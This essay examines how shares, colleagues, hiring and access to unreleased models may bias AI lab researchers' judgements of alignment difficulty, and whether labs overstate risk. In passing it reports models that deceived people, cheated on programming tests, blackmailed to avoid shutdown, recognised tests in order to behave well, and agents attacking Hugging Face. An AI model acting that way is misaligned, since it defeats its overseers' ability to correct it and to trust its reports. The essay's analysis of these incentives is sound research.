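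The share price matters more for researchers whose findings could stop a product. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a major new model is too dangerous to release, and the delay lowers the share price by 5%. The average holder would lose $2.2 million. The risk of losing the job would outweigh that loss only if the chance of dismissal rose by more than 8 percentage points. Holding shares is therefore a serious conflict of interest in its own right for people who help decide on releases.

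### What shares do to belief

A researcher with most of their wealth in one company wants it to do well, and the evidence on alignment is ambiguous enough for that wish to affect their judgement. If a model passes a test for sabotage, it may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. Nobody works out a figure like $4,400 before deciding whether a safety paper is convincing, but someone with a stake in the company can lean towards the first explanation without noticing. Experiments in other professions have found self-serving judgement with far less money at stake.

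A lab can gain when catastrophic risk looks high but not when alignment looks hard, so owning shares should bias a researcher's estimates of alignment difficulty more than their estimates of catastrophic risk. A researcher's high public estimate of catastrophic risk therefore doesn't show that their judgement is unaffected by their shares.

The listing could strengthen this pull. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes new pressure from shareholders to make profits. Outside investors can't easily impose their wishes, because the founders together control 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects most of the board, as Bercea explains. Researchers see what these investors think of the company mainly through the share price. Before the listing, staff got a new valuation every few months. Now they can check the price at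 any time, even during a meeting about whether to delay a model.

Anthropic seems to have noticed the danger. Fortune (2026) reports that it asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The question may discourage people who care mostly about money, but candidates who stand to gain millions have a reason to give the answer the interviewer wants. Even a sincere answer from someone who owns no shares is a poor guide to how that person will judge evidence after owning shares for three years.

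A better test would compare researchers who joined just before the company's valuation jumped with those who joined a few months later, just after it. The two groups may have similar views but hold equity of very different value. If researchers with the larger stakes later came to rate alignment as easier than similar colleagues did, that would be good evidence that the money had influenced them. Without such a comparison, it is plausible that equity affects researchers' beliefs, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

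### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In a 2024 LessWrong post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies avoid a conflict of interest by paying cash instead of shares to the people who judge whether a model is safe to release. He argued that nearly all staff at these companies, including those evaluators, receive much of their pay in shares that would probably lose value if their employer stopped building and releasing models. The people whose job is to raise the alarm could therefore lose huge sums by doing it. Scholl suspects that alignment is hard, but he thinks companies would need to get basic precautions like this one right even if it were easy.

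Cash pay removes both parts of the cost in the formula above. An evaluator who owns no shares loses nothing when the price falls and forfeits no unvested equity on leaving. They could still lose their salary, but a year's pay is far less than $26 million. This may be the proposal's biggest advantage, although Scholl's argument is mostly about the share price.

Anthropic could now afford to pay its safety staff in cash instead of equity. Replacing $1 million a year in equity for each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted would cost $119 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The same amount would have been almost a third of its 2024 revenue, although it had fewer people to pay then.

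Equal pay is harder to define. If evaluators receive the shares' grant-day value in cash, they miss any later rise. Someone who took $1 million in cash in 2024 would have ended up with $65 million less than a colleague who took average options. Many good researchers might then prefer to work on making models more capable. If the company instead promised to make up the difference later, the evaluators' pay would depend on the share price again.

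New pay rules would leave evaluators with the shares they already own. They had few chances to sell before the listing, but a company could now require them to sell as the restrictions end. The executives who act on evaluators' reports would be a bigger problem, because they would still have a financial stake in the findings. Paying evaluators in cash can make their reports more honest, but it doesn't reduce that stake. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, but the remaining fifth comes to about $4 billion each.

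### The argument over Joe Carlsmith's shares

Scholl raised the matter again in November 2025, when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, announced that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it, but that fear of losing a cash salary can bias people too. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep the decision under review. He could give much of the money away, and he also wanted financial security, the freedom to choose later work and the ability to help his family.

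The good that donations could do is a reason to accept a conflict of interest, but it doesn't reduce the conflict, and Carlsmith didn't claim that it does. The strength of that reason depends on the researcher's job. A junior researcher with little say over releases can do a lot of good by donating $10 million and little harm by being slightly too optimistic. If someone decides whether a dangerous model is released, even a small bias might do more harm than any donation could offset.

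Another Anthropic employee in the discussion defended holding equity. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of theirs to charity and expected to donate most of the rest, but had not yet had a chance to sell any. Such a pledge reduces what the employee personally stands to lose. But Anthropic matches pledged shares with its own. According to Mint, staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later arrivals can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one for each.

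For someone with $44 million in vested shares, the effect would be:

| | No pledge | Half, matched three to one | A quarter, matched one to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee keeps | $44m | $22m | $33m |
| Shares for charity, including the match | $0 | $88m | $22m |
| Total that depends on the share price | $44m | $110m | $55m |
| Loss if the price falls by 0.01% | $4,400 | $11,000 | $5,500 |

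The early employee who pledges half has less to lose personally, but the total that depends on Anthropic's success is two and a half times as large. If this employee values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents of personal money, the pledge increases the incentive to see the company do well. The pledge also shifts the bias from personal gain towards a good cause, which people may find easier to excuse. The problem ends only when the charity sells the shares and puts the money into something else. An employee who wanted to avoid the conflict could donate early and ask the charity to sell as soon as it can.

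The same employee also argued that personal equity adds almost nothing to a motive most colleagues already have. Other staff own far more, and much of that money will go to causes this employee supports, so a committed altruist would want Anthropic to prosper even without owning any shares. The employee estimated that this existing motive makes up 99% of the total. The arithmetic is reasonable, since if only 1% of the staff's $232 billion went to the same causes, that would be $2.3 billion, and an average personal holding would add just 2%.

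This may be a good defence of one person's decision to keep the shares, but it implies that the wider problem is worse. If it is right, Scholl's remedy would remove only a small part of the bias, because an evaluator paid entirely in cash would still want the company to succeed for the sake of its employees' future donations. The argument also assumes someone who cares no more about their own money than about anyone else's. Most people would be swayed a good deal more by $44 million of their own than by a colleague's.

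The employee also reported arguing inside Anthropic for things that would cost the company money, without ever thinking about the shares. Another participant objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee remained confident in the report but accepted that outsiders had no reason to take it on trust. Arguing for expensive measures is better evidence than the employee's memory of what they were thinking, but it can't show how many other measures seemed unnecessary to them.

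Holding shares can also make a researcher's warning more persuasive, because colleagues who hold them too may listen more closely to someone arguing against his or her own financial interest. One commenter in the thread could imagine this working inside the company but doubted that it mattered much with the public, who often assume that talk of extinction is good for business and struggle to tell what is in the company's interest. For a researcher who speaks mainly to outsiders, giving up the shares is probably the clearer signal.

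The Anthropic employee did not claim to be unbiased, but equity seemed to them to matter far less than having a secure, prestigious job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings and enjoying being in the know. Even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco seemed to affect a person's outlook at least ten times as much as equity did.

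## How do colleagues and access to unreleased models change what researchers believe?

The Anthropic employee's ranking was one person's impression, but the influences it placed near the top would affect even someone who had given away all their shares. Safety researchers work every day with people who have tied their careers to the same company. They also see models and test results that outsiders don't, and they keep that access only while the company trusts them.

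### Joining for the mission

A researcher who thinks alignment is hopeless but works at a company racing to build powerful AI may feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. They can resign, or decide that their presence makes a bad situation slightly better. People also often relieve this discomfort by changing the belief, and a researcher who comes to think alignment isn't hopeless can keep their job, friends and self-respect.

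In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. There, he heard Sam Altman argue that moving quickly towards very powerful AI would be safer because it would avoid a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could later make progress dangerously sudden. Ngo "flinched away" from the thought that Altman might not mean it. He changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the world's computing power.

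Ngo generalizes from cases like this. He thinks alignment researchers at the labs did much to speed up AI while believing they were making it safer, and that many can't admit it because they want to stay in "networks of power, money, and ideological security". He calls producing the opposite of one's stated goal pessimization, and argues that researchers slip into it easily because they can justify almost any project by imagining what would have happened without it. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. A colleague presented it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined, and much of the code was later reused in ChatGPT.

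Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied in the comments that he had argued against the honesty justification at the time with everyone involved. He had the same employer and many of the same colleagues, so a shared mission doesn't determine what everyone believes. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thought few people could keep resisting like that for long. In his account, people's beliefs drift until the choice that brings them money or status looks harmless or even helpful, and almost nobody consciously decides to endanger the world for those rewards. He argued that intelligence doesn't protect people from this because clever people invent better justifications.

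Other commenters thought Ngo blamed too much on motives. One argued that alignment is so poorly understood that people with different starting assumptions will reach opposite conclusions even without bias. Another pointed out that Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for a small research organisation, which people seeking prestige would be unlikely to do. Ngo withdrew a claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been unwilling to hold back an important paper, after a reader showed that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. He also conceded that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the labs' harshest critics, had welcomed one of Christiano's papers from OpenAI, and called this a surprising and useful fact.

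Ngo's account of his own flinching deserves more weight than his account of other people's, because he experienced it firsthand and it is embarrassing to admit. However, people who leave a company may remember working there as worse than it felt at the time.

A comment on a related essay, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, points to a simpler sign that loyalty affects judgement. The commenter worried that staff at many AI companies believe their own company would use power better than whichever one would replace it. They can't all be right, because if someone ranked the companies by how responsibly they would use power, staff at the lowest-ranked one would be wrong about any rival that replaced it.

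Groups outside the labs also exert social pressure. In comments on Ngo's essay, Habryka wrote that working at a lab is "a pretty big hit to your reputation" in his circle, and another commenter said they deliberately avoid friendships with lab staff. A third told Ngo that his contrarian essays probably earn him more respect than his job at OpenAI did. Someone in those circles who began to find alignment easier than expected would also risk losing friends.

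### Colleagues as a filtered sample

*Irresponsible Companies* argues that a company could gamble with the world even if almost every employee would rather it didn't. In the essay's example, a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. Its owners can lose no more from the end of the world than from bankruptcy, so a company that followed only its financial interests would take the gamble. It would still need staff who went along with it, and one way to get them is to hire people who sincerely believe that the risk is much lower than 10%.

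The selection effect can also change the minds of the people who get hired. Suppose five equally well-informed people put the risk at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, which averages 10%. The three least worried take jobs at a lab. The one who said 10% now has colleagues who say 2% and 6%, and gives all three opinions equal weight, which is sensible when everyone is equally well informed. That researcher's estimate falls to 6%, not out of self-interest but because the researcher forgot to count the two more worried people who never applied.

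Gao also commented on this essay, calling selective hiring "very real". He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. He guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI don't regard extinction as a serious risk. A surprised reader asked whether a taboo stopped colleagues from discussing it. Gao said it didn't take a taboo, because most people anywhere treat their job as a job and don't settle deep disagreements with co-workers. If he is right, worried researchers at OpenAI meet more indifference than argument, which can make their fears seem eccentric.

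*Irresponsible Companies* describes a second mechanism, divided information. If someone has to know three facts to recognise a danger, and three teams each know one, nobody will raise the alarm. Gao thought this had mattered little so far, because OpenAI hadn't often kept projects secret from its own staff, and secrecy rarely decided whether someone worried about extinction. He added that teams in large companies stop talking to each other unless somebody makes them, so the problem could grow without anyone planning it.

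Promotion probably matters more. According to Gao, companies give more people and computing power to work that is obviously useful to them, so an alignment project gets a huge boost if it makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. He thought this probably explained why so much "alignment" work at labs concerns the model on sale rather than the much more powerful systems that might follow. This focus could also affect estimates of alignment difficulty, because researchers who work on faults they can find and fix will see steady progress and may come to expect the same on problems nobody has yet been able to study.

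The essay presents these mechanisms as possibilities and makes no claim about which matter most, while Gao describes one company from the inside. But the two accounts agree about hiring, and Gao had no obvious reason to concede the point.

### Influence that depends on trust

Labs can give safety researchers things that no charity could. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on AI far more capable than people, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. Staff can also study a model before its release and argue against releasing it. This access and support depend on the company's goodwill, which is why Nanda feared that public trouble would make managers listen less to his colleagues.

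A researcher who wants to protect this influence has a reason to save blunt criticism for a more important decision. But each new model is more powerful than the last, so the next decision always seems more important than the present one, and the researcher may never voice the criticism.

Ngo makes Christiano his main example. He searched for public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there and found only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo accepts that few people criticise their employer in public, and that he did no better himself. But he complains that readers took the silence of such a respected researcher as approval of OpenAI's whole strategy. Ngo says Christiano had opposed part of that strategy inside the company.

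Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise very capable AI, gave the most detailed reply from inside a lab. He said he had found Anthropic's leaders generally responsive to good arguments, and that if they had tricked him into believing this, they would probably trick others too. But he thought that joining a lab to gain political leverage was currently a weak plan, because employees will lose influence as AI does more of the research. If he is right, researchers who stay quiet now to keep their influence will lose influence anyway.

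Marks also explained that he avoids publicly denouncing or promoting groups because he wants readers to take his words at face value. That is a reasonable policy, and he was frank in other ways. He warned people considering a job at a lab that its staff might give them a one-sided picture, and advised them to consult someone who works elsewhere. But outsiders cannot distinguish a researcher who avoids such public statements on principle from one who avoids them for fear of losing access.

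Staff can also get into the habit of staying silent. In the same thread, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as unhelpful alarmism rooted in science fiction, then steer the conversation towards health or climate. The commenter said that relaxing this policy took months of internal argument, and that middle managers resisted the change less as supporting safety work became good for a person's standing. The commenter still felt too well trained in caution to say more about DeepMind's attitude to rival labs.

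Researchers with access to unreleased models aren't necessarily rewarded for being calm about risk, because at a lab where managers admire people who find faults, a researcher might gain influence by being worried.

### Seeing what outsiders cannot

Insiders also have better evidence, which is a good reason to listen to them. But most test results on current models can support more than one conclusion.

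Suppose two researchers think alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They watch an unreleased model pass a test for sabotage. Both think a model would pass 90% of the time if alignment were easy. The first thinks it would pass 60% of the time even if alignment were hard, because a badly aligned model might recognise the test and behave. For the second, that figure is only 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

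First researcher: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% likely to be easy

Second researcher: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% likely to be easy

The researchers saw the same result and reasoned correctly from it. They disagree only about how easily a model can fool the test, and wishful thinking could influence that judgment.

The example also suggests a way to detect this. If the model had failed, the first researcher's estimate would have dropped to 20% and the second's to 12.5%. A researcher who finds a pass very reassuring should find a failure very alarming. If they celebrate passes but explain failures away, something other than the evidence is influencing their beliefs.

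### Jan Leike's growing optimism

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, published an unusually detailed account of how inside evidence changed his mind. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls getting "pretty nervous" in 2025. Training by trial and error had made models more capable, but several had begun to deceive people or cheat on programming tests, and most were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had the highest deception rates yet, though Anthropic fixed most of this before release. Leike wrote an internal memo about his fears. By January 2026 he thought the memo had been too pessimistic, and he was more optimistic about alignment than ever.

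Most of Leike's evidence comes from automated audits. Anthropic gives one AI model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and has it try to make the model under test misbehave. A third model judges the conversation. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available.

| Leike's reason | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models did much better in audits between May and November 2025, and some rivals' models improved too | Similar audits of the released models, but not of the versions Anthropic kept to itself |
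| Simple extra training cut misbehaviour such as blackmail to essentially zero | How released models behave, but not how closely the training resembled the tests |
| When Anthropic removed one set of training data, Opus 4.5 recognised tests less often and also behaved better | Very little, since only Anthropic can compare the two versions |
| Claude writes almost all of the team's research code and passes its interview on research ideas | How useful Claude is to researchers elsewhere, but not the interview or the team's records |
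| Models improve in small steps, so safeguards can improve along with them | The record so far, but not whether it will continue |

Leike infers from the experiment with the removed data that models recognising tests explains little of the improvement, though he says he can't tell whether the same is true of other companies' models.

He doesn't claim these methods would work on AI far more capable than people. He says researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" for now because they can still read and understand what today's models produce. Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on tasks that are difficult and hard to grade, and made little progress. He plans to build a trustworthy AI that is as good as people at alignment research, then have it work out how to align its successors.

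A commenter on the essay objected to this part of the plan, arguing that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike had suggested asking models to repeat important results many times. If each check had a 20% chance of missing a flaw, three independent checkers would all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but three copies that make the same mistakes would still miss it 20% of the time. The commenter added that researchers make small judgements throughout their work, such as which results to plot, so people couldn't check those judgements separately.

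Ngo objects that a model good at alignment research will be almost as good at making AI more capable, so the work will speed up the race. He also thinks Leike often focuses on worlds where alignment is relatively easy. Mowshowitz had said in 2023 that he couldn't see how OpenAI's version of the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

Anthropic uses its audits both to decide what to fix and to measure its progress. A better score may therefore mean that the models are safer, or that Anthropic has become good at removing the kinds of misbehaviour the audits detect.

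### Hiding the employer's name

One way to separate argument from pressure is to ask which of the essay's reasons would still persuade a careful reader who didn't know the author's name or employer.

Much of Leike's case could be made without lab colleagues or access to unreleased models, because people outside the labs have reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at two independent safety organisations, quit his job because he thought current methods would be enough. Like Leike, he argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation,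 found that basic methods of supervising AI had worked better than he expected, though he thinks much of this will stop working once models are far more capable than people.

Carlsmith also supported trying to automate alignment research before he joined Anthropic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he concluded that the plan could fail in many ways but that people should try extremely hard to make it work, because otherwise AI might speed up the work of making models more capable while safety still depended on a small number of slow humans.

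These people are not completely independent of the labs. They read the labs' papers and test the labs' models, and many of them know researchers there. If the published evidence is too optimistic, it will mislead them too. Their agreement shows that someone can find the argument convincing without being paid by a lab, but not that the argument is correct.

The experiment with the removed data fails the test, because an anonymous claim that deleting some unnamed data improved an unnamed company's model would persuade nobody. Leike's position gives him a stake in the result, but it is also the only reason to think he knows it, so hiding his employer removes the evidence along with the possible bias. For a claim like this, a reader has to ask whether he would have reported the opposite result. There are some signs that he would. He took bad results seriously in 2025, and he admits in his essay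 how little progress his team made on tasks that are hard to grade.

Leike's job history gives only a little evidence about whether working at AI labs shaped his views. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) shows that he was already defending essentially the same plan at OpenAI, a year before he resigned and moved to Anthropic, so Anthropic didn't persuade him of it. But he had worked at DeepMind before that, and nobody knows what he would think if he had spent ten years at a university instead.

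Hubinger and Leike both work at Anthropic but emphasize different things. Hubinger adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document for his colleagues, and he thanks Leike for discussing it. Like Leike, he considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and regards supervising AI more capable than people as the central unsolved problem. But he put the difficulty in his title, while Leike's subtitle is "But it increasingly looks solvable". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, a rival with its own products to defend, struck a similar balance in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

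Three insiders with access to two companies' private results therefore describe much the same situation as Greenblatt does from outside. Colleagues and access may still have influenced how hopeful Leike feels about the part that nobody has solved, because he has the least evidence there and must rely most on his judgement.

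## Do incentives also push researchers to overstate the risk?

Many critics of the AI companies make the opposite accusation. They think insiders exaggerate the danger because alarm is good for business.

### The case that alarm pays

Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain and co-founded the teaching company Coursera, made this argument in full in New Delhi in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he thinks talk of AI ending the world brings a company publicity, convinces investors that its technology must be powerful, and helps persuade governments to restrict free models, which threaten any company that has spent billions training its own. He told a US Senate forum much the same in 2023 (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026).

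Regulation can favour a large company even if it applies to everyone. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, the rule would cost it about 0.06% of its revenue, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The investor Steve Eisman, who predicted the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the labs badly need such an advantage. He argues in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'* that nothing protects their business from competitors, so they are trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

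The critics' evidence is mostly about timing. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight in which both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress that September. This timing is consistent with both a sales campaign and sincere alarm, because a more capable model is worth more to investors and is also more dangerous.

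Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, has made two accusations against Anthropic's Dario Amodei that don't fit together well. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun wrote in November 2026 that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It also reports Anthropic's denial that it ever sought a ban. A few weeks earlier, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) had quoted LeCun calling Amodei "completely deluded". If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, so he isn't exaggerating his estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is too high.

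LeCun also told Forlini that the warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", while Ng considers them great publicity. Neither man is neutral, since both work in the industry and LeCun's new company is pursuing a different kind of AI.

Most of these accusations concern companies and their leaders. Safety researchers would have their own motive to overstate the risk, because a team that might prevent extinction has a better claim to staff and computing power than one that fixes minor faults. If alarm does help safety teams get resources, it hasn't gotten them a large share of computing power at Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July.

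A team that called its problem hopeless would struggle to get money too. The best argument for a bigger budget is that the problem is grave and the team is making progress on it. So a researcher who thinks alignment is trivial has a reason to make it sound harder, and one who puts it near "P vs. NP" on Olah's scale has a reason to make it sound easier.

### How well the accusation holds up

A motive alone doesn't show which way someone is biased, because arguments from motive are easy to make for either side. Specialists in extinction risk gain status if people think the risk is high, and AI developers profit if people think it is low. Someone could make either argument about nuclear war or climate change without knowing anything about the subject.

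For years, most of the industry's richest companies discouraged talk of extinction, which suggests that such talk did not help the industry as a whole. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a meeting in 2014 at which Zuckerberg tried to talk Elon Musk out of his public warnings, with LeCun there to help. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would come to see companies like his as dangerous.

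These examples are evidence against an industry-wide plot to exaggerate the risk, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that a few labs exaggerate it. Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers, and Meta has given models away, so both would lose from restrictions that a lab with closed models might welcome. OpenAI provides stronger evidence because it joined Google and Meta in opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to impose binding safety rules on AI developers. We might expect a lab that wanted regulation to hold back its rivals to support the bill, or at least to ask for a version that suited it better.

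Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites Amodei's early statements as evidence against that accusation. Amodei was debating how to prevent a superintelligent AI from destroying humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Alexander also argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who work there.

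This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell a product, but it doesn't rule out that lab leaders adjust what they say to suit their business needs. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. He may have changed his mind as the technology developed. But if business influenced what he said in those years, when OpenAI was growing quickly and seeking investment, it made him sound less worried.

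Investors' reactions are harder to interpret than either side admits. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said investors would demand a large discount if the labs' safety claims were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Brad Gerstner, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, saw "huge appetite" for the shares. Anthropic's listing succeeded, so the warnings can't have frightened many buyers away, but buyers didn't necessarily take them as advertising. An investor who fully believed in a 10% risk of extinction would gain nothing by buying other companies' shares instead, because extinction would make those worthless too. Only smaller disasters, such as an accident that led governments to shut Anthropic down, would give that investor a reason to ask for a lower price.

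### What Anthropic told investors

What a company says about extinction risk in a prospectus should be a better test of its sincerity than what it says in an interview. The State of AI, a news site, observed that Anthropic could talk about extinction at little risk to itself until it had to describe the subject in a document its officers and directors sign.

Anthropic published the document on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages (28%), according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That is about twice the share in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and of harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

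US law makes it safer for companies to list many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if a company's registration statement leaves out a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company can be liable even if the omission was an honest mistake, and so can its directors and the banks that sell the shares. A company that leaves out a danger could lose billions after an accident, so it has good reason to add a paragraph about it. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

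The extinction warning is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Suppose a company that sincerely feared extinction would include the warning 95% of the time, while one that privately thought it was nonsense might include it 90% of the time because it would be hard to drop after years of repeating it in public. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company was sincere should then raise that estimate to only 51% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)).

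Other admissions are more informative because they are poor advertising. In a draft seen by Reuters, Anthropic wrote that models' awareness of being tested puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Business Standard). The public version adds that AI's contribution to research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Both statements are about how far Anthropic can control its models, which is much closer to alignment difficulty than to how powerful the product is.

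Leike had instead emphasised that models' awareness of being tested explained little of the improvement in his company's audit scores. Both statements can be true, because a test can be unreliable even if an improvement in its scores is mostly real. But Leike could choose what to emphasise, while the company faced lawsuits if it left out the bad news.

### Admitting danger without admitting loss of control

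A lab can profit from the claim that its technology is dangerous while depending on the claim that it can control that technology. The accusations that researchers are pushed to overstate the danger and to understate the difficulty of alignment could therefore both be true.

| What a lab might tell the public | What a customer or investor might conclude | What a government might conclude |
|---|---|---|
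| AI isn't very dangerous | It may be less powerful than people claim | There is little need for rules |
| AI is dangerous, but we can control it | It is powerful and safe to buy | Careful companies should lead, and others need restraint |
| AI is dangerous, and nobody can control it | The product may soon be illegal | Everyone should stop, including this lab |

The position in the second row is the most profitable one for a lab that is ahead. Anthropic's prospectus comes close to it in places. Hindustan Times reads the prospectus as pairing the existential warning with the suggestion that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the risk.

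You can't tell from a headline probability which of the last two rows a speaker has in mind. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The invented numbers below illustrate how two people could reach that figure in very different ways.

| | Chance that alignment is hard | Chance of catastrophe if it is easy | Chance of catastrophe if it is hard | Total |
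|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 20% | 70% | 18% + 7% = 25% |
| Second person | 50% | 10% | 40% | 5% + 20% = 25% |

Suppose two people both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. The first gets most of that 25% from cases where alignment is easy but people misuse AI or build it carelessly, which is an argument for keeping the most careful company in front. The second gets most of it from cases where alignment is hard, so even a careful company may fail. A lab could encourage its staff to talk openly about a 25% risk and still prefer the first person's reasons.

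Some public statements don't fit this account. In September 2026, Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The State of AI noted that he still worked there. Anthropic evidently doesn't require its researchers to claim that the problem is under control, but it is unclear whether they can also say that the company should therefore stop.

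### Slowing down and stopping

Arguing with Nanda about interviews, Soares saw a huge difference between a lab that admits "lots of risk" and one that asks governments to shut down every lab, including itself. A lab might sincerely believe that it should build AI only because others will anyway. Such a lab could be expected to say that it would rather everyone stopped, and Soares found it conspicuous that labs didn't say so. He had heard that elected officials noticed this too and concluded that the labs didn't mean their warnings.

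Nanda agreed that the difference was large but doubted that a few researchers could make up for their chief executives' silence. He would have been shocked to see more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees make such a statement. Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one lab making one would make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually their leaders, to say the same.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Faster progress since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had helped convince him. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the labs, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes China. Anthropic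 committed only to the first step.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects other executives' replies, which were mostly friendly. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies needn't wait for the exemption from competition law that Amodei wanted. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* saw an attempt at "regulatory monopolies", a criticism close to Ng's complaint about the labs.

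A slowdown would limit Anthropic as well as its competitors, so it isn't an obvious way to gain an advantage. But the leading company would gain the most if everyone kept their current position. Whether Anthropic benefits would depend more on the details of the rules than on the general call for a slowdown. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should exempt smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. That exemption would cover the startup in the earlier example, but not a rival whose free models are nearly as good as Anthropic's.

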